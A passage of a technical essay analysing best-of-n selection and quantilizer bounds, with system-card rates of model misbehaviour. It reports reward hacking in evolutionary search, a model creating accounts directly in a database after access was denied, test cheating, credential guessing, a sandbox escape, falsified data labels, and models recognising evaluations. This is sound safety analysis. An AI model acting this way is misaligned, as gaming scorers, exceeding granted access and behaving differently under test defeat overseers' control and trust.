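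As the first section reported, the quantilizers beat the reinforcement learner every time, but only the hopper showed a clear gain over plain imitation. Sample size may be part of the reason, since the top 1% was about 38 games for the hopper but only nine for the car and four for pinball.

In pinball, the one task that Taylor's guarantee covered, the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell, which suggests that the trained networks weren't reproducing the intended selection. The bound applies to exact quantilizers, and Carey notes that a network trained on a finite set of games can do worse. The results are therefore weak evidence about how close hidden cost comes to the bound. The experiments also didn't include best-of-n.

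### Heavy-tailed scoring errors

Quality can also return to the base level even when the scorer has no systematic preference for bad answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is an error independent of V. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of being very large shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if X is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and large values of V are sufficiently rarer than large errors, then

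E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

A quantilizer chooses at random from outputs that score above a cutoff t, so the theorem applies to quantilizers directly. It also applies to best-of-n because the runner-up's score acts as the cutoff and rises without limit as n grows.

As a worked case, suppose half of all answers are worth 0 and half are worth 10, so the base average is 5. Compare two scorers. The first has an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. The second has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. These are the average true values a quantilizer gets:

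| q | Heavy-tailed error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| 1% | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| 0.1% | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| 0.01% | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.001% | 5.2 | 9.9 |

At q = 0.01%, the heavy-tailed scorer's cutoff is about 105. A worthless answer needs an error of 105 to reach it, which has a probability of about 1 in 11,100. A valuable answer needs an error of 95, which has a probability of about 1 in 9,100, so it is only about 1.2 times as likely to reach the cutoff. With the normal error, the cutoff is about 45, and a valuable answer is about 70 times as likely to reach it as a worthless one. The heavy-tailed scorer looks better at q = 10%, so a test with mild selection would favour the scorer that does worse under strong selection.

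The hidden cost doesn't go up in this example. Measured as the shortfall from 10, it is 5 under the base distribution and never more than 5 after selection. An independent error gives worse answers no advantage, so at worst selection brings no improvement. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that grew into the paper, objected that ending up where you started isn't catastrophic. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a skill completely, and that a model no better aligned than its base model would still be a bad outcome.

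Other commenters doubted the independence assumption. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well and still fail completely on one written to manipulate the reader, and that error is not random noise. The GSM8K results support this doubt. Independent errors can't push accuracy below the base model's level, but OASST pushed it below that level for all four base models, so its errors must have been related to whether answers were correct.

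Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, but the scores seemed mostly light-tailed. If errors are light-tailed and independent of value, selection should keep improving quality, so they too think quality fell in the 2022 experiments because error and value were related.

A scorer that is more accurate on the best answers can even make selection work less well. In their example, true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers between −1 and 1, and none on the rest. About one draw in a billion scores above 6 because it is that good, while about one in a thousand does so because it is an ordinary answer that the scorer overrated. Almost all the top-scoring answers are therefore ordinary, and extreme selection gains nothing. If the scorer made the same errors on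 every answer, harder selection would keep finding better ones.

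## Whether the bound survives repeated selection

The bound on expected hidden cost covers one choice, but a system that carries out a long task makes many. A coding agent, for example, may choose a file to open, a command to run and an edit to keep for each bug it fixes. If it uses best-of-n each time, each choice can multiply the expected hidden cost by at most n, but expected harm that depends on the whole sequence can grow by a far larger factor.

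### Taylor's two games

Taylor worked through a case in which a player makes only two choices. The player names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two separate games, and that number is the score. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly.

A quantilizer with q = 12.5% can treat each game as its own choice, so both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1. It can also treat the pair as one choice and rank pairs by their total. The top eighth is then the set of pairs that add up to at least 1.5, such as 0.95 and 0.6.

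Suppose hidden cost arises only when both numbers exceed 0.875, which happens once in 64 times under the base distribution. Quantilizing each game makes it certain, so the expected cost rises 64-fold. Quantilizing the pair makes it happen one time in eight, an 8-fold rise that exactly meets the bound for q = 12.5%. Best-of-8 shows the same pattern:

| Rule | Expected total score | Chance that both numbers exceed 0.875 | Multiplier on this cost |
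|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1.00 | 1.6% | 1 |
| Best of 8 pairs | 1.58 | 11.7% | 7.5 |
| 12.5% quantilizer on pairs | 1.67 | 12.5% | 8 |
| Best of 8 in each game | 1.78 | 43% | 27.6 |
| 12.5% quantilizer on each game | 1.88 | 100% | 64 |

Best-of-8 in each game also has a worst case of 64, which it approaches if the cost falls only on pairs whose numbers are both very close to 1.

The separate choices carry extra risk and also score higher. But a quantilizer on pairs with q = 1/64 has the same multiplier of 64 and a slightly higher expected score, as Taylor's optimality theorem implies.

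### From two choices to many

Suppose a task has T steps, and at each step the system draws n options from the base distribution, given everything that has happened so far. The single-choice proof applies at every step, so selection makes no option more than n times as likely as it was. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of its step probabilities, so the factors multiply:

S(a₁, …, a_T) ≤ n·B(a₁) · n·B(a₂ | a₁) · … = n^T · B(a₁, …, a_T)

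The multiplier on expected hidden cost is therefore at most n^T. With 8 options at each of 10 steps, that is 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion. If the system instead generates 8 complete trajectories and selects once among them, the multiplier is at most 8. Both procedures generate 80 steps in total.

Selecting among whole trajectories gives a smaller multiplier but much weaker selection. Suppose the total score is the sum of ten independent ranks. Taking the best of 8 at every step gives an expected total of 8.9 out of 10, while the best of 8 whole trajectories averages 6.3. To average 8.9 with whole trajectories, a developer would have to draw about 770,000 of them. The multiplier would then be 770,000, more than a thousand times lower than for stepwise selection, but the computation would be nearly 100,000 times greater.

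One forum commenter makes the related point that when a quantilizer chains 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile, the resulting policy is not at the 99th percentile. The commenter thinks some of this is unavoidable, because curing cancer requires doing something people don't normally do. They suggest that moderation in each action might still help, but in ways that nobody yet understands well.

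The full factor of n^T requires harm that depends on every step. If the steps are independent and the harm depends on only k of them, the multiplier is at most n^k. In the earlier example, one patch in 1,000 cheats its tests, and the cheats score highest. Suppose one cheat disables an alarm and another hides the fault that the alarm would have caught, so users are harmed only if both are present. The base model produces both one time in a million. Best-of-100 on each bug produces both 0.9% of the time, about 9,000 times as often.

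### When costs add up step by step

At the other extreme, each step has its own cost and the total is their sum. Each term then rises by a factor of at most n, and so does the total:

E_S[c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ n·E_B[c₁] + … + n·E_B[c_T] = n·E_B[c₁ + … + c_T]

A company that answers a million unrelated questions with best-of-100 therefore causes at most 100 times the expected harm of answering them all with the base model.

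This holds only if earlier selections don't change the base cost of later steps. Suppose an agent runs a server, and every day without backups has a hidden cost of 1. Under the base distribution, the agent has a 0.1% chance each day of switching backups off if they are on, and a 10% chance of switching them back on if they are off. In the long run, backups are off one day in 101.

If the agent now draws ten options each day and picks the one that saves the most storage, it switches backups off about ten times as often. It switches them back on only if all ten draws propose it, which has a one in 10 billion chance. Within a few years, the backups are off almost permanently. The total cost rises about 101-fold, even though the costs are additive and no daily choice exceeds its factor of 10.

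Taylor illustrates the warning about additivity with a hypothetical system that buys or sells one share of Google every minute, with a coin flip as the base distribution. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. If the trades happened to spell out the source code of a dangerous AI, the harm would come from the whole sequence, because no single trade does any damage.

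Each trade in the pattern has a base probability of one half, so no selection rule can make it more than twice as likely. If costs were additive across trades, the system would be at most twice as harmful as coin flips. But a best-of-20 rule whose scorer happened to score the right bit higher every minute would miss a bit only when all 20 draws were wrong, about once in a million minutes. It would write the entire million-bit program 39% of the time, while coin flips would do so with probability 2^−1,000,000.

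There is no reason to expect a score based on trading profit to favour those bits, and Taylor says that quantilizing each trade independently would not produce the program. The example shows only that the additive assumption does not rule the program out. Taylor thought independent quantilization was usually safe, and asked for an assumption about costs that would permit it but forbid the encoded program.

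### Kosoy's quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a rule for sequences, called quantilal control, that drops the requirement about later base costs. It applies to a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states in which the agent's current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The hidden penalty depends only on the state, and the total penalty is a weighted sum over time.

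Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that a policy π spends in state s, with later times usually counting for less. Let σ be the reference policy, which plays the part of the base distribution. The rule chooses the policy that maximizes

Σ Z_π(s)·R(s) − η · max Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)

where R(s) is the reward in state s and η is a limit on the reference policy's expected penalty. The maximum in the last term is a density ratio, but it compares time spent in states and ignores how likely each action was. The whole term is the largest expected penalty the policy could incur.

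In the backup example, this ratio reflects the slow drift that the daily limit does not. A policy with a ratio of at most 10 could leave backups off on no more than about 10% of days. If each day without backups saves 1 unit, then over the long run the rule leaves them off permanently only if 101η is less than 1, meaning that even the worst possible harm from such a day would be smaller than the saving.

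Kosoy proved that the best policy under this rule need depend only on the current state and the time, and with geometric discounting, only on the state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random. An algorithm can compute it in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

The number of states makes the algorithm hard to use in practice. To cover Taylor's trading example, the state would have to include the file, which can take 2^1,000,000 values by the end. The algorithm also requires the transition probabilities, which nobody can write down for a language model acting in the world. Kosoy listed unknown and partly observable environments as future work.

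### Training on selected outputs

Repetition has a different effect when a developer trains the model on its own selected outputs, because each round selects from what the last round produced. Suppose the model learns its best-of-n distribution exactly in each round. After one round, a single draw from the new model has rank u or lower, measured against the original model, with probability uⁿ. For best-of-n on the new model, that probability is (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u^(n²). After r rounds with the same scorer, the exponent is n^r, so a single draw from the model is equivalent to best-of-n^r on the original.

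The process works like a knockout tournament. Five rounds of best-of-4 have the same result as putting 1,024 original draws into one contest. These are the effects on the patch example:

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent to | Single draw is a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 draw | 0.1% |
| 1 | Best-of-4 | 0.4% |
| 2 | Best-of-16 | 1.6% |
| 3 | Best-of-64 | 6.2% |
| 4 | Best-of-256 | 23% |
| 5 | Best-of-1,024 | 64% |

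A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor sees at most a fourfold rise in any output's probability. But after five rounds of best-of-4, deploying the last model with best-of-100 is equivalent to using best-of-102,400 on the original model. Changing the scorer between rounds breaks this exact equivalence, but r rounds of best-of-n can still raise an output's probability by a factor of at most n^r, because each round can multiply it by at most n.

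*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) bases a training method on this identity. It trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution of an "anchor" model, then makes the newly trained model the anchor and repeats. The practical version uses n = 2 and shifts the anchor slightly after every training step. On a summarization task, the reward soon stopped rising when the training target was a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 distribution, but it kept rising with the repeated version.

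Sessa and colleagues count it as an advantage that nobody has to choose the final n in advance. This is a drawback for the bound, because the multiplier grows for as long as training continues. With exact learning, 10 rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024, and 20 rounds to best-of-1,048,576. This growth looks mild when measured by KL divergence, as is usual, because the KL after r rounds is about r·log 2 − 1 nats. It rises linearly while the worst-case multiplier doubles every round. Sessa and colleagues report a steady, linear rise in KL when training the language model Gemma 7B, and they present it as a sign of stability.

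Variational best-of-n removes the sample budget in another way. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, estimate each output's rank from a sample of the original model's outputs and use reinforcement learning to bring the model close to the best-of-n distribution. Here n is only a number in the training objective, so a developer can raise it from 100 to 10,000 without drawing more samples. People who see best-of-n as a maximizer on a sample budget rely on a larger n requiring more compute for sampling, and that doesn't hold for this method.

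### What imperfect imitation does to the bound

No model learns its target exactly. Let S be the best-of-n distribution and L the distribution that the model actually learns. For any output a,

L(a)/B(a) = (L(a)/S(a)) · (S(a)/B(a))

Best-of-n keeps the second factor at or below n, but training doesn't limit the first factor, because a small KL divergence still allows a huge rise in the probability of one rare output, as the first section showed. A model could be within 0.01 nats of best-of-100 and still produce a one-in-a-billion output once in 1,000 samples.

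A weaker guarantee survives. If L and S differ by at most δ in the probability they give to any set of outputs, then

P_L(disaster) ≤ n·P_B(disaster) + δ

With a base rate of one in a million and n = 100, the first term is 0.01%. δ is at most the square root of half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality), so a model within 0.001 nats of its target could have a δ of up to 2.2%, more than 200 times the first term. The added term has no upper limit if the measure of harm is unbounded.

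Later rounds can amplify such errors. Suppose the first round accidentally gives a probability of one in 100,000 to an output that had zero probability under the original model, and the scorer ranks that output highest. Four more rounds of best-of-4 raise its probability to about 0.26%, which exceeds any multiple of its original probability because that probability was zero.

Learning errors can also reduce harm, because training may never encounter a rare output. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems, with another language model as the only judge of its answers. Some judges accepted empty tricks as correct, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The original model produced such tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and without help none of them took hold in 300 training steps. If such answers always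 won, five rounds of best-of-4 with exact distillation would have raised their share to around 10%.

When they planted the tricks in the starting model at rates between 0.3% and 4%, the judge's flaws did get exploited. The best predictor of which trick took hold first was its rate in the starting model multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. This product correctly predicted the first trick in all 12 main runs in which any took hold, while the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in 6. The starting distribution therefore still matters under repeated selection. But the product predicted only the first trick. In some runs, another trick with a lower product took over later because the judge accepted it more often.

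### Mixing original data back in

A developer can stop the multiplier from compounding by including enough original data in every round. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn from images people have picked out of K candidates, as users of image generators do when they choose one of four. They assume that people are more likely to pick images with a higher reward but don't always pick the best, so the selection resembles soft best-of-n. Each round multiplies an image's probability by less than K. If a model trains only on picked images, its output converges over many rounds to the images with the maximum reward.

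Now suppose that a share f of each round's training data consists of picked images and the rest comes from the original distribution. If the largest density ratio so far is M, the next one is at most

(1 − f) + f·K·M

When f is less than 1/K, this never exceeds (1 − f)/(1 − fK) after any number of rounds. With K = 4 and f = 20%, the limit is 4, while five rounds without original data would allow 1,024. The logarithm of this limit is the bound that Ferbach and colleagues prove for the KL divergence. So their theorem, which they present as a stability result, also gives a guarantee of Taylor's kind if the model learns the mixture exactly. For K = 4, the argument gives no limit when f is 25% or more.

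In their tests on small photographs, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its own label, which doesn't explicitly depend on what the picture shows. Over ten rounds of training on selected images alone, the mix of subjects became increasingly uneven. When two-thirds of the data were real photographs, the mix stayed roughly even.

### Search that builds on earlier attempts

Many systems improve an answer by showing the model what it has already tried. If the model reads its first draft and the score before writing a second, the second draft doesn't follow the base distribution. By the counting argument, the returned draft's expected cost is still at most the sum of all the drafts' expected costs, but the later drafts' expected costs have no fixed relation to E_B[c]. They may be lower, if the model corrects its own mistakes, or much higher.

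Suppose an exploit has two parts. One in 1,000 fresh programs contains the first part, and one in 100,000 contains both. The first part alone raises the score a little, so the search keeps that program and edits it. Each edit has a 1% chance of adding the second part. After 200 attempts, the search has found the whole exploit 10.5% of the time. Best-of-200 would find it 0.2% of the time, the most the bound allows for 200 draws.

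AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, searches in roughly this way. According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), it keeps a population of programs, uses language models to modify them, scores the results and feeds the best into later generations. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve also stores the best solution so far and reuses it in later steps.

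Exploits are common in practice. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran over 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. It reports that reward hacking was a "frequent failure pattern" even though an automated critic checked each experiment for known loopholes before it started. In one case, AlphaEvolve defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant.

Two papers from IBM Research allow a closer comparison with independent draws. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks, running each method 40 separate times on each task for 200 iterations per run. One task was to schedule 300 transactions as quickly as possible, but the scorer never checked that a program had scheduled them all. In 2 of the 40 runs of one method, AdaEvolve, the winning program scheduled only 3 transactions and scored about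 21,000. The best program that scheduled all 300 scored about 4,400.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared the same methods with 8,000 programs that the model wrote independently. The best of these scored only about a fifth as much as the exploit, so none can have used it. But in the worst evolutionary run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the exploit, and over a third of all candidates matched its score.

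These figures don't prove that evolution exceeded the best-of-n bound. Finding no exploit in 8,000 samples is consistent with a base rate of almost 0.04%, at which best-of-200 would return the exploit about 7% of the time. AdaEvolve's rate was lower, at 2 runs in 40, or 5%. The clearer difference is in how the exploit spread. It made up a third of one run's candidates, which independent draws could not have produced at that base rate.

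*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns about this spread and describes Vesper, a system designed to prevent it. After each program passes its tests, a separate AI agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper doesn't use suspected exploits as parents for later programs, but exploits that the agent misses can still spread.

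A developer can also apply the bound to complete runs, treating each as a single draw. If 40 runs are independent, the best of them has an expected hidden cost at most 40 times that of one run. The developer then has to measure the cost of one run, because the base model's cost no longer determines it. At AdaEvolve's rate of 5%, keeping the best of 3 runs would yield the exploit 14% of the time, and keeping the best of 40 would yield it 87% of the time.

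The alternative is to return to independent draws. Oved and colleagues found that one evolutionary step used about six times as many tokens as one independent sample, because the model has to read earlier programs. When both methods used the same number of tokens and the exploits were removed, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher in 12 of 15 comparisons and 23% to 28% higher in the other three, all on one geometry problem. Those results used gpt-5-mini. With gemini-2.5-flash, evolution did more than 50% better on a task about routing data between cloud servers. Independent draws therefore keep the guarantee with little loss of performance on some tasks, though with 8,000 draws the multiplier is 8,000.

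## How costly the outputs of real base models are

The bound for best-of-n is reassuring only if a single draw from the model is safe enough. In 2026, AI companies published several rates of bad behaviour for their trained models, ranging from under 0.01% to more than half of outputs. The range is wide partly because some rates come from ordinary use and others from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

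### Rates in ordinary use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI estimate rates of unwanted behaviour by replaying real conversations. They take a conversation that a user had with an earlier model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write its own. They argue that most safety tests give little evidence about rates because they cover too few situations, are unrepresentative and are easy to recognize as tests. Their study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 categories of unwanted behaviour. According to The Decoder, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases. OpenAI used this method to estimate that 99.9534% of outputs from its model GPT-5.4 Thinking would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves a violation rate of about 0.047%.

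OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar simulation for Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra redid the last turn of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, while another language model simulated the tools. An automated monitor read the model's reasoning and graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%), and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 (0.135%). Neither received a severity-4 flag, which requires a broader misaligned plan.

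The 95% interval for Astra's true flag rate is roughly 0.043% to 0.088%, which accounts only for chance. The monitor's mistakes add more uncertainty. If it wrongly flagged one clean output in 2,000, that alone would produce about 27 flags, and any harm it missed would raise the true rate of harmful outputs.

Selection could also favour the kind of behaviour that was flagged. In one case, a user asked for fake accounts in a test workspace. Astra was denied access through the normal route, and it created the accounts directly in the database through an administrative connection. A scorer that only checked whether the accounts existed would rank this above an honest report that access had been refused.

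Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in monitored internal traffic, Fable 5.1 got around restrictions to reach a user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one response from the model, and a long task can take many. If a task takes 100 completions and each has a 0.01% chance of such behaviour, the chance per task is about 1%. A developer who selects the best of n finished attempts at a task has to multiply this per-task rate by n to bound the risk.

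Anthropic also measured cheating during training. A second model looked for episodes in which Mythos 5.1 tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials, and checked whether training had rewarded the attempt. On a large family of coding environments, the rate of rewarded cheating was about 0.06%, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. But on environments shared with recent models, Mythos 5.1 attempted to cheat in roughly 20% of episodes. The base rate is about 0.06% if only successful cheating does harm, and closer to 20% if the attempt itself does, for example by breaking into another system. At 20%, the bound allows best-of-5 to attempt to cheat every time.

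### Rates on prompts chosen to provoke

Other tests deliberately make misbehaviour tempting. The table combines results from the two companies' system cards with figures for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of its system card:

| Test | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks an off-limits service planted near a very hard hacking problem | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% |
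| Same test | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |
| Falsifies data labels in a simulated research task | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% (36 of 100) |
| Same test | GPT-6 Astra | 0.17% (17 of 10,000) |
| Attacks outside targets in a simulated security exercise | GPT-6 Astra | 12% (60 of 499) |
| Same exercise, with internet access more explicitly ruled out | GPT-6 Astra | 0.4% (2 of 500) |
| Cheats on unfamiliar computer-use tasks | Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 15% |
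| Cheats on impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% |
| Same problems, with an instruction not to cheat | Claude Mythos Preview | 20% |

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran the data-label test, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran the security exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol's 55.4% is about 400 times its rate of serious flags on ordinary coding tasks. The two rates measure different behaviour, so the ratio reflects more than the difference in prompts. Neither rate applies to the model in general, so a developer needs one measured on prompts like those the system will receive.

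On the impossible problems, only a cheat can pass the tests. If every problem had a cheating rate of 37.5%, best-of-10 would return a cheat 99% of the time. With the instruction not to cheat, it would still return one 89% of the time.

Anthropic traced part of the problem on computer-use tasks to training environments that showed a login screen without supplying a password and rewarded the model for guessing one. In later tests with a similar screen, every production Claude model guessed credentials every time. Anthropic found that around half of its computer-use environments encouraged or allowed hacking, and removed those from future training runs until it could improve them.

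### From rates to bounds

Multiplying a measured rate by n gives the highest chance of a bad output that the bound allows:

| Behaviour and base rate | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | Bound is empty from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 gets around restrictions, under 0.01% per completion | under 0.1% | under 1% | under 10% | n = 10,000 or later |
| Astra receives a serious flag on ordinary coding, 0.063% | 0.63% | 6.3% | 63% | n = 1,595 |
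| Astra falsifies data labels, 0.17% | 1.7% | 17% | empty | n = 589 |
| Astra attacks outside targets, 12% | empty | empty | empty | n = 9 |

Once np reaches 1, where p is the base rate of bad outputs, the simple bound allows every returned output to be bad. If the draws are independent, the exact worst case is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 63% at np = 1 when p is small. A developer who knows p can therefore give a little tighter bound.

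These are worst cases, in which the bad outputs always get the highest score. Uncertainty about the base rate also makes the bound uncertain. Two attacks in 500 runs are consistent with a true rate between about 0.05% and 1.4%, so the bound for best-of-100 could be as low as 5%, or it could exceed 100% and rule nothing out.

### How bad outputs are spread across prompts

An average rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt has a 0.1% chance of a bad output. It could also mean that one prompt in 1,000 always gets a bad output and the rest never do. The two cases look the same with one draw per prompt, but selection affects them very differently. For worst-case selection, the overall rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ across prompts:

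| How the 0.1% arises | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% on every prompt | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% on one prompt in 10 | 0.96% | 6.3% | 10% |
| 10% on one prompt in 100 | 0.65% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100% on one prompt in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Selection can't produce a bad output on a prompt where the model never writes one, or make one more likely where the model always does. The top row, where bad outputs are equally likely on every prompt, is the worst case for any given average rate of bad outputs.

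The spread of bad outputs across prompts also limits how much a good scorer can help. Suppose the scorer always ranks bad outputs last. If every prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad output on each draw, best-of-2 returns one only when both draws are bad, which happens once in a million times. If instead one prompt in 1,000 always gets a bad output, selection can't help with that prompt, and the developer has to change the model or refuse the prompt.

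OpenAI's Codex simulation drew one final turn from each model for each task, so its 34 flags could reflect either situation. Rerunning the flagged tasks would help distinguish the two. If a share s of them are flagged again, worst-case selection from two draws multiplies the overall flag rate by 2 − s, which almost doubles the rate when s is near 0 and adds almost nothing when s is near 1.

### Estimating rates too small to observe

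Simple counting fails when the behaviour is very rare. OpenAI saw no severity-4 flag in 54,218 outputs. N clean outputs put the rate below about 3/N, so this result only shows that the flag rate is probably under 0.0055%. The bound for best-of-100 is then 0.55%, which is far too high for a catastrophe. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise criticises deployment simulation for losing resolution as events become rarer.

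*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each prompt by measuring the probability p that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can calculate p from the model without sampling when the answer is fixed, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, but they have to sample repeatedly to estimate it for open-ended behaviour.

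The method then extrapolates from the riskiest prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the theory of extreme values suggests that the top scores follow a straight line:

log(1/N) = a·ψ + b

Here 1/N is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extends the line to the share that matters in deployment.

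−log p shrinks by a constant factor each time N grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and if it keeps halving, the forecast is at least 10⁻² for one prompt in 10,000 and at least 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A test with a single output for each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have shown nothing wrong.

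To test this method on misaligned behaviour, they generated 100,000 sets of instructions that assigned Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. Under each set, the model answered two-option questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. They used 100 to 1,000 of these sets to forecast the highest probability of a bad answer among 10,000 to 90,000 sets. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When none of the sets used for the forecast had pushed the probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively.

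They also forecast how often the probability would exceed 50%. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. That is a large improvement, but an elevenfold error in a base rate makes the bound for best-of-n wrong by the same factor. The questions were synthetic, the forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and the method assumes that deployment prompts resemble the tested ones. Where the method works, it also describes the spread across prompts by estimating how many have a high p.

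Later work tries to measure very small probabilities of bad outputs for a given prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws from an altered model that produces bad outputs more often. The paper creates this model by steering the original's internal activations. To correct for the alteration, it weights each bad output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 100 of 500 outputs from the altered model are bad and their weights average 1/2,000. The estimated rate for the original model is then 0.2 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000.

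The method can estimate rates of about this size with 500 samples. Plain sampling would usually find no bad output in 500 draws, and would need about 100,000 draws to find ten. But if the altered model misbehaves in a different way from the original, the samples will rarely include the outputs that matter, and the estimate will usually be far too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) likewise stresses the need to find where the original model's probability of failure lies. It also explains that such small rates matter because, with a billion users running agents, a failure rate of one in a billion can still produce many failures.

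### Training to make bad outputs rarer

A developer can also lower the base rate of bad outputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces one, so it becomes inefficient as the model improves and bad outputs become rarer.

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second model to produce outputs that the main model might plausibly write and that a reward model scores low. Their training method, RePULSe, then lowers the probability of these outputs in the main model while continuing to raise average reward.

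Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on a small model that completed one sentence with at most two tokens (words or parts of words), so that they could calculate the total probability that it produced a listed bad word. Standard training reduced this probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe reduced it much further with almost the same average reward. With models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, RePULSe also gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of very low-scoring outputs, even though the main model received half as many updates because the second model used half of the samples. Zhao and colleagues expect that finding bad outputs may be harder when the original model rarely produces any, as is the case for the largest commercial models.

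Best-of-n already discards outputs that its own scorer rates low, so RePULSe training against the same scorer would hardly change what users receive. RePULSe would help if its reward model gave low scores to harmful outputs that the selection scorer missed. Cutting the rate of those outputs tenfold would allow ten times as many draws under the same bound.

### Rare outputs that are far worse than the rest

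Expected cost can be high even when bad outputs are rare. Suppose each serious flag in the Codex simulation stands for $1,000 of harm. The base cost is then $0.63 per task, and best-of-100 has an expected cost of at most $63. But the simulation results are also consistent with a severity-4 rate of 0.0055%. If each severity-4 output did $1 billion of harm, that rate would add about $55,000 per task to the base cost. Showing that these outputs add less than $0.63 would take nearly five billion clean outputs.

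Anthropic concedes that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterize well, and calls this an inherent limit of behavioural evaluation. In a separate post on its cybersecurity incidents, it writes that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviours before release is still difficult.

Restricting what a single output can do is more practical. If an isolated environment capped the harm from one output at $10,000, the unseen outputs could add at most about $0.55 per task, and the bound for best-of-100 would be about $118. These figures hold only if the environment enforces the cap. In one of thousands of trials by an outside tester, Fable 5.1 exploited a flaw in its isolated environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, and the tester has fixed the flaw.

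### Models that behave differently under testing

The multiplier applies to the rate in deployment, and a test measures that rate only if the model behaves the same way in testing as in deployment. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning effort setting and 51% at the maximum. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo thinks the low rates of misbehaviour it found are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

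Replaying real tasks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than its predecessor. This supports the comparison between the two models but doesn't establish either one's true rate, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of this when it analyzed Mythos 5.1's internal activity.

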